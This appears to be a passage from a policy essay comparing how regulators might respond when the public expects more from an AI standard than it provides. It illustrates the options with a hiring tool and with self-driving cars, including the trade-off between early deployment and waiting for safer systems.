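A regulator who finds that people expect more from a standard than it provides has four main options. The table applies them to the hiring tool.

| Response | What would change | Cost and delay | Reliance on stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the minimum better | The label states what the laboratory tested | Low | Almost none |
| Raise the minimum | The limit falls from 3 to 1 wrongful rejection per 1,000 | Three times as many clean trials, and some tools stay off the market | High, if surveys set the limit |
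| Let the public help set it | Applicants and employers discuss the limit before the committee decides | Months, and again when the technology changes | High, but for considered views |
| Publish graded results | Every maker reports error rates on the same test | Tests for all, but no wait for a pass | Low, because buyers choose for themselves |

Explaining a standard better is always worthwhile, because it takes little effort and inaccurate beliefs help nobody. But it is a poor answer to someone who understands the standard and objects to it. It can also become an excuse, because a committee that blames every objection on public misunderstanding will never discover that its standard is too low.

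The main argument against raising a minimum standard is that delay can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study that estimated the United States could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years by allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than average drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early use would also give companies the experience to improve the cars faster.

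The benefit of self-driving cars depends on how much people use them. In a region with 1,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer would prevent 100 deaths if they did all the driving. If they did only 11% of it, matching the share of Americans willing to ride in one, they would prevent about 11. Cars that are 80% safer and do 75% of the driving would prevent 600. Waiting five years for the safer cars, instead of using the 10% safer ones in the meantime, would therefore result in about 55 more deaths, but the safer cars would prevent that many within five weeks of their arrival.

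But that calculation assumes that the safer cars will arrive in five years even without the early ones. If companies can only improve their cars by running them on public roads, a strict minimum could delay the safer cars indefinitely. Liu and colleagues also see a danger in allowing barely safer cars, whose crashes could turn the public against the technology. Survey answers are therefore useful for predicting whether people will use a product, even when the answers are too unstable to set the legal limit.

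The same argument is weaker for hiring tools. Employers can keep reading applications while a maker improves its product, so a delay means more work and expense for them, and possibly less fair decisions for some applicants if the recruiters are worse than the tool. A regulator would need to know how often recruiters wrongly reject people before deciding that 3 per 1,000 is too many.

Publishing results would avoid a single cut-off. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt favour something close to this for questions of fairness, suggesting that standards should require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting so that people with local knowledge and a legitimate role can decide what is acceptable. A hospital and a supermarket could then use the same figures and reach different decisions. Accuracy figures can also help people choose better products, as the simulated market for AI systems showed.

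However, the person who reads the published results is often not the person at risk. A passenger can refuse to enter a self-driving taxi, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars drive past her. An employer can compare the error rates of ten hiring tools and still buy the cheapest, while the applicants have no say. Published results work best where buyers bear the consequences of their choice, as with a music app or an investment adviser. Where other people bear the consequences, a legal minimum is still necessary, and their views should count for more than the buyers' in setting it.
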